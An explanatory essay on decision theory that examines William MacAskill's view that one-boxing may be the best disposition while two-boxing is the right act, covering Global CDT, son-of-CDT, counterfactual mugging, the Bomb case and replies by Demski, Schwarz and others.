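# Can one-boxing be the best disposition and two-boxing the right act? The dispute over MacAskill's view

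## What did MacAskill say about acts and dispositions?

Most work in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is about which act someone should choose, given what she believes and wants. One can also ask which disposition she should have, where a disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. The two questions sometimes seem to have conflicting answers. In Newcomb's problem, people who tend to take one box end up far richer than people who tend to take two, yet there is a strong argument that anyone actually facing the boxes should take both. So perhaps one-boxing is the best disposition and two-boxing is the right act.

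The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) proposed a view of this kind in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, posted on 13 September 2019 on LessWrong, the main forum of the self-described rationality community. Most of the post is a criticism of functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had proposed as a rival to the two standard theories. The view about dispositions is sketched in one short section near the end. MacAskill apologised in advance that the post was sloppier than a philosophy paper.

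### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

Robert Nozick brought Newcomb's problem to philosophers' attention in 1969. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with a 99% success rate has already predicted the agent's choice and left. If she predicted one-boxing, she put the million in the opaque box; otherwise she left it empty.

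The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers do better on average. They have a 99% chance of finding the opaque box full, so they average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxers find it full only 1% of the time, so they average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The case for two-boxing is that the predictor has gone, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 instead of nothing).

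All three theories tell the agent to pick the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ, supposing a) × U(oⱼ)

Here a is an act, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is how much the agent values outcome oⱼ (in these examples, its dollar amount), and P(oⱼ, supposing a) is the probability of that outcome supposing she does a. The theories differ over how to suppose that she does a.

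Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability to evaluate an act by what the agent would expect if she learned that she had done it. The right act is the one that would be the best news. Learning that she had one-boxed would make it 99% likely that the box is full, so under EDT she one-boxes.

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, including the probability p that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is therefore worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

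On FDT, the agent considers each possible output of her decision function, the abstract procedure that turns her beliefs and goals into a choice. She supposes that the function gives that output wherever anyone runs it or models it accurately, including in the predictor's head. If the output is one-boxing, the predictor probably foresaw it. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she one-boxes.

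FDT and EDT differ when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be evidence of cancer, so EDT, in its standard form, recommends abstaining. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, since the lesion does not model anyone's decision. As MacAskill sums it up, EDT counts every correlation between an act and the rest of the world, CDT counts only causal ones, and FDT adds to the causal ones only those that run through the agent's algorithm.

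### Criteria and procedures

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that agents who follow it get more utility. MacAskill agrees with the spirit of testing theories this way but finds the test ambiguous, and he uses distinctions from moral philosophy to explain why.

An evaluative focal point is a kind of thing that a theory evaluates. Toby Ord, whose doctoral thesis MacAskill recommends on these matters, credits the term to Shelly Kagan in the conference paper *How to be a consequentialist about everything* (2008). Acts are the usual focal point, but a theory can also evaluate motives, characters, dispositions or sets of rules, and it can be direct or indirect about each. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism is direct about sets of rules, which it ranks by their consequences. It is indirect about acts, which are right if they conform to the best rules, so a right act may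 have worse consequences than some alternative.

MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, and he illustrates the difference with chess. The standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and does better with rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. Most utilitarians treat their theory the same way. Their criterion is that right acts maximise total wellbeing, but they advise people to follow ordinary rules about lying, kindness and giving. Someone who has never heard of utilitarianism could satisfy the criterion in every act, and someone who learns of it might satisfy it less often than before, perhaps because she starts to seem like a person who uses others.

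MacAskill then asks which of these things FDT is about. He collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares measure success by how well FDT agents do in life, by average winnings over repeated trials, by performance in a class of "fair" problems, and by how the agent would fare in possible worlds other than her own. He thinks the most common reading is that they want the theory that would produce the most utility over a lifetime if an agent ran it. On that reading, FDT evaluates procedures directly and acts only indirectly, and an act is right when it conforms to the best procedure. CDT and EDT are criteria that evaluate acts directly, so he says FDT is "not playing the same game".

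Even if the theories are judged as decision procedures, MacAskill doubts that FDT is the best one. He argues that the best procedure depends on what the world is like, and illustrates this by asking which theory he would want his child to adopt. He adds that no human could follow any of the three theories from moment to moment, and that the best procedure for a person is a set of rough heuristics. Pointing out that FDT gets more expected utility in the classic cases doesn't settle the matter, because the parties disagree about how to calculate expected utility, and a causal decision theorist will answer that two-boxing has more.

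Wolfgang Schwarz had already raised a similar complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*, after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin a person unless she pays $1. Among people already facing this threat, those who follow CDT and pay do much better than those who follow FDT and refuse. But if we also count how often each kind of person is threatened, FDT followers may do better, because blackmailers who know their character leave them alone. Schwarz accepts that the second comparison makes sense. He thinks an engineer would make it when choosing a decision rule to build into an agent, but he does not think the result shows that refusing to pay is rational.

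Yudkowsky and Soares do move between the two questions, but they have an argument for treating them together. They offer FDT both as a principle for action and as a method that a person or a machine could follow step by step. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance to some act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. On that principle, an act is rational if the commitment or policy behind it is rational. MacAskill's own proposal depends on denying that acts inherit their rationality in this way.

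### Global causal decision theory

MacAskill credits the rationality community with paying attention to what sort of agent to be, which he finds missing in academic decision theory. He thinks this doesn't require FDT, since philosophers can apply whichever decision theory they favour to agents and dispositions as well as to acts. He defines *global expected utility theory* as the view that, for any evaluative focal point x, the right x is the one that maximises expected utility. The wording follows Philip Pettit and Michael Smith's formula for consequentialism in ethics. Global CDT is the version that calculates expected utility causally, so an act is right if doing it would cause the best expected outcome, and a disposition is right if having it would.

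Ord points out that such formulas leave open whether they concern having motives or instilling them, and the best motives for a person to have may not be the best ones for her to instil in herself or in somebody else. MacAskill speaks of the right sort of person "to be" and the rational disposition "to have", so his claims are about having a disposition rather than instilling one.

His worked example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. He gives no payoffs, so the ones used here come from Yudkowsky and Soares. If both players cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player therefore gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other does. MacAskill says that on Global CDT, defecting is the right act, at least if the other player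 would spend the money badly (which removes any reason to want the other player to be paid), but the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

The second claim holds only under certain conditions. MacAskill gives three examples: the agent may face Prisoner's Dilemmas repeatedly, her opportunities to cooperate may depend on whether she has cooperated before, or other people may be able to tell what sort of person she is, independently of what she does in the dilemmas. He ends the list with "and so on", but in each example he gives, being a cooperator causes others to treat her better.

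Some of these conditions support his point better than others. With repeated play and a reputation at stake, an agent who defects today can lose tomorrow's cooperation, and CDT already counts that loss against the act. If the loss exceeds $1,000, cooperating is the right act as well as the right disposition, so the two conflict only in a last round or in a round that nobody will hear about. The condition about readable character separates act from disposition more clearly. Suppose the other player can see what sort of person the agent is before choosing, and cooperates only with cooperators. Being a cooperator then brings her $1,000,000, while being a defector would bring $1,000. Yet once the other player has chosen to cooperate, she would still get $1,000 more by defecting.

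MacAskill says in one sentence that similar things hold for blackmail and for Parfit's Hitchhiker. In the blackmail case, someone known to refuse to pay attracts fewer threats, but paying may be the better act once a threat has arrived.

Parfit's Hitchhiker, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure with higher stakes. A person is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares treat being left to die as equivalent to losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, so on CDT she should keep the money. The same is true on EDT, since she already knows that she is safe. On FDT she should pay.

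Global CDT also evaluates the dispositions. If the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest promises, a person disposed to pay has a 99% chance of getting the ride and losing $1,000, and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, for an expected loss of $10,990. A person disposed not to pay has a 99% chance of losing $1,000,000 and otherwise loses nothing, for an expected loss of $990,000. Having the first disposition when the driver stops causes a far better expected outcome. Global CDT therefore implies that one should be disposed to pay, even though paying is the wrong act.

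MacAskill sees the same pattern in ethics, where people who keep promises and stick up for their friends without working out the consequences will do more good than people who calculate every time. He also mentions an alternative closer to FDT, on which the right rules are those that would work best if all agents followed them, and an act is right because it conforms to those rules, as on Hooker's view. He considers Global CDT more promising.

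Some writers call behaviour like the hitchhiker's payment "rational irrationality". MacAskill rejects the phrase because it suggests that one thing, the act, is both rational and irrational. On his view, the act is irrational and the disposition that produced it is rational. Parfit, the phrase's best-known user, draws the same distinction, so the difference between them is mostly verbal. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argued against David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in the agent's interest to have. Parfit imagines a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber sees no point in threatening him. Taking the drug is rational, but if the man then burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, that act is irrational, even though the insanity that caused it is useful.

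"Two-level view" is a convenient label, though not MacAskill's own, for the claim that an irrational act can come from the disposition it is rational to have. The view is distinct from R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism. Hare's levels are two ways of thinking, everyday moral rules and a more critical kind of reflection for unusual cases, whereas MacAskill distinguishes between two things to evaluate, acts and dispositions. A person could accept MacAskill's distinction whatever she thinks about how people should deliberate.

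MacAskill's section on Global CDT does not mention Newcomb's problem or say that one-boxing is the right disposition. He comes closest in an earlier passage about his child, where he would hope that she adopts EDT or FDT in some circumstances involving predictors and CDT in others. He offers this hope about which theory she adopts as an objection to the claim that FDT does best everywhere. Pairing a one-boxing disposition with a two-boxing act extends his view, and it needs its own argument because the predictor may have finished her work before the agent acquires any disposition.

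## Does causal decision theory favour being a one-boxer?

It depends on when a person becomes a one-boxer. Suppose the predictor has not yet examined her and will base the prediction on the disposition she has when examined. A one-boxing disposition would then cause a 99% chance that the opaque box is full, so its expected value is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for a two-boxing disposition. EDT and FDT give the same figures for the two acts, but a causal decision theorist can accept them for the dispositions because the disposition affects what goes into the box.

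Now suppose the predictor has already finished, and let q be the probability that the box is full. A disposition acquired at this stage affects which boxes she takes, but it cannot affect q. The one-boxing disposition is worth q × $1,000,000 and the two-boxing disposition is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Global CDT therefore favours the two-boxing disposition by $1,000, whatever q is. This is the usual argument for two-boxing, applied to the disposition instead of the act.

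On Global CDT, one-boxing is the best disposition and two-boxing the right act only for someone whose disposition formed early enough to influence the prediction. In the usual version of the case, the agent first hears about the boxes after the predictor has left. If she has no settled disposition by then, Global CDT implies that she should both take two boxes and be disposed to do so.

Someone who doesn't know whether the prediction has happened can combine the two calculations. Let r be the probability that it still lies ahead, and suppose she will face the problem exactly once. Becoming a one-boxer gains her $979,000 if the prediction is still to come and costs her $1,000 if it isn't. This is worth doing if r exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1%, so a causal decision theorist who expects to meet a predictor some day has a strong reason to become a one-boxer now. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional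 Decision Theory* makes the same point about designing agents. If someone builds an agent that will later face Newcomb's problem, she causes both the agent's choice and the prediction of it, so CDT recommends building a one-boxer.

These sums assume that the disposition matters only in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, objects that it might matter elsewhere. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she has worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but people with the one-boxing disposition leave with $1,000 and people with the two-boxing disposition leave with $1,001,000. Planning to one-box in the original problem and two-box in Newcomb's Revenge doesn't help, because the demon considers only the original problem.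 Schwarz thinks that the two problems are equally far-fetched, and that we therefore can't say which disposition is better without more information about the world. A reader replied that people reward trustworthy characters all the time and that vengeful demons are rare. That seems right about everyday life, but it makes the case for the one-boxing disposition depend on empirical facts.

### The long-dead predictors

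In the passage about his child, MacAskill imagines a world with long-dead predictors who can no longer influence anything. If he didn't know what was in the opaque boxes, he would hope she adopts EDT or FDT. If he did know and she didn't, he would hope she adopts CDT.

The first of these hopes is hard to read as a causal evaluation. The predictors died long ago, so the theory the child adopts has no effect on what is in the boxes. Adopting CDT would make her $1,000 richer, so on a causal evaluation her father should hope she adopts it, whether or not he knows what the boxes hold.

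The hope makes sense as a judgement about good news. If her father doesn't know what is in the box, learning that she is a one-boxer should make him 99% confident that it is full. If he has already looked inside, he learns nothing more about the contents from her decision theory, and the only remaining difference is the extra $1,000 she would get by taking both boxes. So news value changes with what the father knows, as MacAskill's hopes do. Unlike Global CDT, a global version of EDT would rank the child's dispositions as MacAskill does.

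MacAskill was answering a remark by Yudkowsky and Soares that it would be "great news" to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and he had not yet introduced Global CDT. The passage doesn't contradict his proposal, but it can't be used to show that Global CDT favours being a one-boxer.

He says something similar about a gene that causes cancer. If his daughter might have the gene, he would hope that she adopts EDT. This surprised one commenter, who pointed out that she would already either have the gene or lack it, and asked, "What difference would that possibly make?" The commenter would hope that she has no desire to smoke, but not that she follows EDT. The commenter is right that adopting EDT can't change whether she has the gene. The example is doubtful even as a judgement about what would be good news, because hearing that she has adopted EDT is reassuring only if people without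 the gene are more likely to adopt it. If the gene affects the desire to smoke but not people's views about decision theory, her adopting EDT is no evidence about whether she has the gene.

The same commenter would want a child to follow FDT in Newcomb's problem, although the contents of the boxes are as fixed as the gene. Someone who accepts FDT can consistently distinguish the two cases, because under FDT the prediction depends on the agent's decision function and the gene does not. A causal decision theorist has to treat the two cases alike.

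Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested in another comment on MacAskill's post that FDT itself fits into the global framework, which would evaluate the output of the agent's algorithm for given inputs. Demski argues that even a global form of CDT would then favour the outputs that FDT recommends, in so far as intervening on the output also affects a predictor running the same algorithm. A causal decision theorist will reject this condition when the predictor is long dead, because the predictor's simulation and the agent's deliberation are separate events, centuries apart, and the later one does not cause the earlier one.

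### Son-of-CDT

People can't rewrite their dispositions at will, but a computer program might be able to. Writers on LessWrong use "son-of-CDT" to mean the decision rule a CDT agent would choose if it could adopt any rule itself or write a successor that followed it.

According to *Son of CDT*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, the successor takes one box if Omega (the stock name for a nearly perfect predictor) examined the successor itself. It takes both boxes if Omega instead examined the original CDT agent and worked out what sort of successor that agent would write. The successor's choice therefore depends on whether adopting the new rule had any causal influence on the prediction, not on the date of the prediction. Even if Omega filled the box a year after the successor started running, the successor would still two-box if Omega used only data from before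 the successor existed.

This can look odd when an agent plays against copies of itself. Suppose a CDT agent that cares only about its own money adopts its new rule on Tuesday and will later play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier, against two exact copies of itself.

The first copy, made on Monday, will go through the same reasoning on Tuesday and adopt its own rule, but nothing the original does on Tuesday causally affects which rule the copy chooses. If p is the probability that the copy will cooperate, a rule of cooperating with it is worth p × $1,000,000, and a rule of defecting is worth $1,000 more. The original therefore adopts a rule that defects against the Monday copy. The copy likewise adopts a rule that defects against the original, and each gets $1,000.

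The second copy dates from Wednesday, so it inherits whatever rule the original adopted. A rule of cooperating with such copies causes both players to cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, whereas a rule of defecting would leave them with $1,000 each. Son-of-CDT therefore cooperates with the Wednesday copy, even though the two copies may resemble the original equally closely.

According to Arbital, the successor treats its creation as "a special moment of magical significance". Any agents it creates will care about that same moment rather than the moments of their own creation. CDT can explain the moment's significance without magic, because adopting a rule is an act and CDT counts only the effects of that act. An agent that also wanted the $1,000,000 from the Monday copy would have to care about correlations that its choice of rule does not cause, so it would already have given up CDT.

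### Counterfactual mugging

The right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on what a disposition can still cause, but in a problem that Vladimir Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), it depends on what the agent has already learned. Omega, who is perfectly honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, and must then decide whether to pay.

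Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a disposition to refuse is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing, so she should keep the money according to both CDT and EDT. According to updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT, she should pay, because an agent should follow the policy that is best by the probabilities she had before she observed anything. A policy is a plan that specifies an act for every possible observation.

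Evaluating policies instead of acts may not be enough to get this result. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation that Rob Bensinger of MIRI published in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked for a case that separates a theory that evaluates policies using all of the agent's current information from an updateless theory. Demski answered with counterfactual mugging. Global CDT is a theory of the first kind, at least on the natural assumption that it uses the agent's current probabilities to evaluate dispositions.

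In July 2026 a proponent of "commitment theory" turned this into an objection to Global CDT. Commitment theory recasts the ideas behind FDT and UDT as advice about commitments, and leaves open which acts are rational. Its central recommendation is to commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The objection is that if a deterministic coin was always going to land tails, it could never really have landed heads. Once the agent knows the result, a theory that uses her current information gives the heads world no weight, even if the theory evaluates dispositions as well as acts.

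The determinism makes no difference. CDT uses the agent's own probabilities, so if she doesn't know how the coin will land, she assigns heads a probability of one half even if the laws of physics already determine the result. A disposition to pay is still worth $4,950 to her. If she knows that the coin has landed tails, the disposition costs her $100 even if the toss was truly random. The deterministic version isn't new either, since Nesov's original post has a postscript in which the coin gives the same result in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds universe.

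The rest of the objection is partly the timing problem again, but now with two deadlines. The table shows how the value of a disposition to pay, relative to a disposition to refuse, depends on when the agent acquires it.

| | Omega has yet to examine her | Omega has already examined her |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know how the coin landed | +$4,950 | −$50 |
| She knows that it landed tails | −$100 | −$100 |

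The upper right-hand cell is like Newcomb's problem after the prediction. The agent can no longer influence whether she would get the $10,000, so the disposition's only effect is a 50% chance of losing $100. The lower left-hand cell has no counterpart in the calculations above. Omega will still respond to her disposition there, but she is certain that the coin didn't land heads, and the response would have paid her only if it had.

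The commitment theorist's further complaint, that Global CDT fails in situations nobody anticipated when forming their dispositions, is too strong. A person who has never heard of Omega can acquire a general disposition to honour any bargain she would have accepted in advance, and Global CDT may well recommend it. But Global CDT can't recommend extending that disposition to a coin whose result she already knows, and on that point it disagrees with UDT.

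How useful such a general disposition would be again depends partly on empirical facts. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Being disposed to pay gains $4,950 on average if one meets Omega and loses $10,000 if one meets No-mega, so the disposition is worthwhile only if one is less than about half as likely to meet No-mega as Omega.

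### Can anyone choose a disposition?

So far the calculations have compared dispositions as though an agent could choose one. Philosophers call this ability binding, the power to commit oneself irrevocably to a future course of action. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two things it might mean. An agent might have extra options, each of which takes her straight to the outcome that some plan would have led to, or she might have extra willpower, so that she always carries out her plans.

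On the willpower reading, binding is no use to an agent who always follows CDT. She would have carried out a plan that agrees with CDT anyway, and she can't carry out one that disagrees with it, because by hypothesis she does what CDT recommends when the time comes. To benefit, she needs the extra options, and whether she has them depends on her situation, since no decision theory can supply them. Meacham points out that even a causal decision theorist who can bind herself will still take both boxes if the prediction was made before her birth.

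Meacham doubts that binding can rescue standard decision theory from its awkward results, since an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem from one who can't. He describes an alternative, cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do, whether or not she ever had the chance. It ranks complete strategies by

CoEU(s) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ, supposing s) × iu(wᵢ)

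where s is a strategy, the wᵢ are possible worlds, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. Since later discoveries don't affect this ranking, the theory removes the second of the two deadlines in counterfactual mugging. Its causal version keeps the first, so a prediction from before the agent's birth is still out of reach.

Schwarz agrees that someone who knows about Newcomb's problem before the prediction should commit herself to one-boxing if she can. But he thinks that doing so would turn her future self into an automaton that takes one box without deciding to. If he is right, her one-boxing is not a choice, so it is not an irrational choice that flows from a rational disposition.

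Penalties, a more ordinary way of binding oneself, cause a different difficulty for the two-level view because they make the useful act rational by changing its consequences. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if she refuses to give Omega its $100. Once she has signed it, she does better by paying, so CDT recommends the act as well as the commitment. The same would be true of someone who agreed, before the prediction, to forfeit $2,000 if she ever took both boxes.

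For the best disposition to produce an irrational act, then, it must be firm enough for a predictor to rely on, leave the payoffs unchanged, and still leave the agent a choice. MacAskill's example of people who keep their promises without calculating seems to fit, but such habits take years to form, so nobody acquires one in a single act. CDT applies to the steps along the way, such as keeping a small promise today, as it does to any other act. It is less clear whether having the finished disposition is itself an option. Schwarz has argued elsewhere that it is surprisingly hard to say what an agent's options are even in simple decisions, and that we can't simply identify them with her intentions. Global CDT can still rank a disposition as the best one to have, but someone who has no way of acquiring it can't use that as advice.

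## Is a theory unstable if it tells you to follow another one?

Abram Demski commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, and MacAskill made some edits in response. When the post appeared, Demski published his comments beneath it, along with a shorter reply. MacAskill had warned that he was unlikely to have time for the comments, and he doesn't appear to have posted any, so other people defended his view.

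Demski finds it confusing that MacAskill accepts so much of FDT in the section on Global CDT yet denies that there is any sensible perspective from which FDT gets more utility. Demski's objection rests on the suggestion that the output of the agent's algorithm for given inputs can itself be a focal point, and that evaluating it yields FDT's verdicts. MacAskill's complaint that the best procedure for a human being is a set of rough heuristics does not apply to this focal point, which concerns the best response to one situation rather than the best general way to think.

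Demski also argues that CDT and EDT are unstable. Someone who used either theory to choose a decision procedure for later problems would choose FDT in many cases, whereas someone who used FDT would keep it. He regards most of MacAskill's distinctions as an attempt to avoid this argument from the best procedure to the best act. He says that separating these levels doesn't block the argument but "only clarifies it".

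### Bomb

MacAskill's main counterexample to FDT is called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the predictor expected her to take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right and so the bomb is in Left. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another prediction.

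According to CDT and EDT, she should take Right. According to FDT, she should take Left, because if her algorithm's output were Left, the simulation would also have taken Left and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when a decision-maker is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield, she should choose the act that yields the most. He thinks the principle should constrain any plausible theory, and that a similar one would cover near-certainty.

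Demski denies that taking Left is bizarre. Let D be how bad burning to death is, in dollars. Someone whose policy is to take Left even if she sees a bomb will find one only if the predictor errs, so her expected loss is D ÷ 10²⁴. Someone whose policy is to take Right will almost certainly lose $100. So in advance, the policy of taking Left is better unless D exceeds about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. Demski compares the agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet that had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, and then complains that it was irrational.

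The comparison leaves out that the agent can still take Right and live, whereas the gambler has already lost her money. A commenter who worked at MIRI gave a closer analogy, in which a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin. The agent wins $2 or loses $1. If she loses, she can refuse to pay, but the predictor pays its own losses only if it predicts that she would pay hers. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse, so she never collects anything. The principle also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker. These cases show that a disposition to violate Guaranteed Payoffs can be useful, which MacAskill accepts. They count against the principle only if an act is rational whenever it comes from a useful disposition.

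Another commenter suspected that Bomb is persuasive because of how people react to tiny chances of horrible outcomes. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The policy of taking Left is then better in advance as long as the predictor errs less than about 10% of the time, but an agent who sees the fine in Left still does $900 worse by taking it. FDT's advice therefore still conflicts with Guaranteed Payoffs, though it sounds less wild.

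MacAskill also leaves it unclear what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, its choice is no evidence of what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and UDT also recommends taking Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by making the boxes transparent and stipulating that Omega predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

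If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent may be unable to tell whether she is the simulation. Some defenders of FDT think this gives her a reason to take Left, since a simulation that takes Left does itself no harm and saves the real person $100. But the argument assumes that she cares about the real person. As one commenter observed, UDT ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", so it can't represent someone who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is.

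### Utility according to the prior

Demski thinks the claim that FDT "gets the most utility" makes the most sense as a claim about UDT, which he considers a more concrete version of the same ideas. UDT picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prior, meaning the probabilities that define the decision problem.

MacAskill replied with an example. Suppose that someone's prior was that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. The prior seems to favour avocado, although she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the prior is used to evaluate policies, which can depend on what the agent learns. If the prior gave a 70% chance that she would prefer avocado, always choosing avocado would give her the better sandwich 70% of the time, whereas choosing whichever she turns out to like would do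 so every time. The best policy by her prior is therefore to choose hummus once she discovers that she likes it. In ordinary cases like this one, UDT gives the same advice as updating on the evidence. The two give different advice when somebody else responds to what she would do in circumstances she is not actually in, as in Bomb.

Game theorists can represent such problems as a tree that shows every chance event and every choice a single player might face. They usually require a plan to be best from each point in the tree onwards, even from points the player is unlikely to reach. UDT requires only that the plan be best from the start. Taking Left when it contains the bomb is a terrible move from that point onwards, but it is part of the best overall plan.

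To justify starting from the beginning of the tree, Demski argues that every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction, and that we should judge agents by how well they handle it. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor's accuracy, so almost no one who would take Left ever sees a bomb. CDT and EDT treat Bomb just like a bare choice between an explosion and a $100 fee, while FDT treats the two as very different problems. This rule is a reasonable way to compare agents, but the agent in Bomb already knows how she got there and still has to choose a box. Guaranteed Payoffs is about her choice at that point, so a supporter of the principle has no reason to accept Demski's rule as a test of rational acts.

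### Can an algorithm's output reach a dead predictor?

Demski claims that Left is the best output according to both global EDT and global CDT. For global CDT, this holds only if changing the algorithm's output would also change what the predictor's simulation did.

A programmer who writes the algorithm before the prediction is made can satisfy this condition. So if she expects bomb problems, CDT recommends that she write an algorithm that takes Left. MacAskill has no reason to deny this.

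The agent standing before the boxes can't satisfy it. As in Newcomb's problem, a disposition acquired this late doesn't affect the prediction. So if she has no settled disposition when she reaches the boxes, Global CDT favours both taking Right and being disposed to take it.

One could instead treat the output as the value of a mathematical function, which has no date and is the same wherever anyone computes it. Yudkowsky and Soares call two systems subjunctively dependent if they compute the same function. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) illustrates this with a calculator and a person who predicts that it will answer 76 when given 34 + 42. Both depend on the addition function, although neither influences the other. Changing the function's output would change both the simulation and the agent. But a causal decision theorist doesn't count that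 as causation, and the agent can't change what a function outputs. If Global CDT has to evaluate outputs this way, it agrees with FDT, but only because FDT's account of dependence has replaced its own account of causation.

Demski also suggested an argument that might have closed this gap, which was that since "physics is math", a causal decision theorist must also reason about what would follow if some mathematical fact were different. A commenter replied that physicists can describe a system by its state and ask what would happen if the state suddenly changed, which gives causal suppositions a well-defined meaning. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument, saying it would take more than "physics is math" to make the case.

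The proposed focal point also requires a fact about which algorithm a physical process is running, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only where ours doesn't. It runs the same algorithm as ours if its users read the signs the opposite way, and a different one if they don't. Commenters answered that the two calculators do the same computation under different labels. This deals with the example, but not with MacAskill's wider worry that many processes, including some part of the US economy, might count as running the agent's algorithm by accident. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must rule this out, and called it one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

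Defenders of global CDT therefore concede a lot about designing agents and acquiring dispositions early, but they don't concede that the agent in Bomb should take Left.

### Self-effacing theories

Demski's charge of instability concerns future problems, so it doesn't depend on influencing a dead predictor. But it needs some qualification, because a CDT agent would choose son-of-CDT, which agrees with FDT only where her choice can still affect the prediction. FDT doesn't always recommend itself either. MacAskill imagines a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, and there FDT would presumably recommend abandoning FDT. Demski sets such cases aside as unfair, but he concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares should have described a setting where fairness has a precise meaning. He thinks decision trees provide one, because the payoffs in a tree depend on what the agent would do and not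 on which theory leads her to do it.

The argument about instability continued two months later in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the exchange was between Ben Garfinkel, who described himself as sympathetic to CDT, and Rob Bensinger.

Garfinkel applied the distinction between criteria and procedures to CDT. He used R_CDT for the criterion, which says which decisions are rational, and P_CDT for the procedure of making only those decisions. Someone who believes R_CDT need not build machines that run P_CDT, because building a machine is itself an act, and a different machine might have better effects. R_CDT is therefore self-effacing, meaning that by its own standard people should sometimes not follow it.

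This gives a fairly clear answer to Demski. An agent that runs P_CDT and can rewrite itself will stop running P_CDT, so the procedure is unstable. But R_CDT is a claim about which acts are rational, and it explains why rewriting is right. If the rewritten agent later takes one box, R_CDT still implies that the act is irrational.

Bensinger replied that supporters of FDT haven't overlooked the distinction, and that self-effacement is one of their main objections to CDT. He argued that someone who accepts CDT should not only adopt a few useful rules of thumb but stop using CDT even to decide which rules to follow. She would then be using the awkward son-of-CDT, and Bensinger asked why she wouldn't simply switch to UDT. Garfinkel didn't see why the elegance of a recommended procedure should bear on whether the criterion that recommends it is true. He seems right, since the most useful procedure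 for an agent could easily be inelegant.

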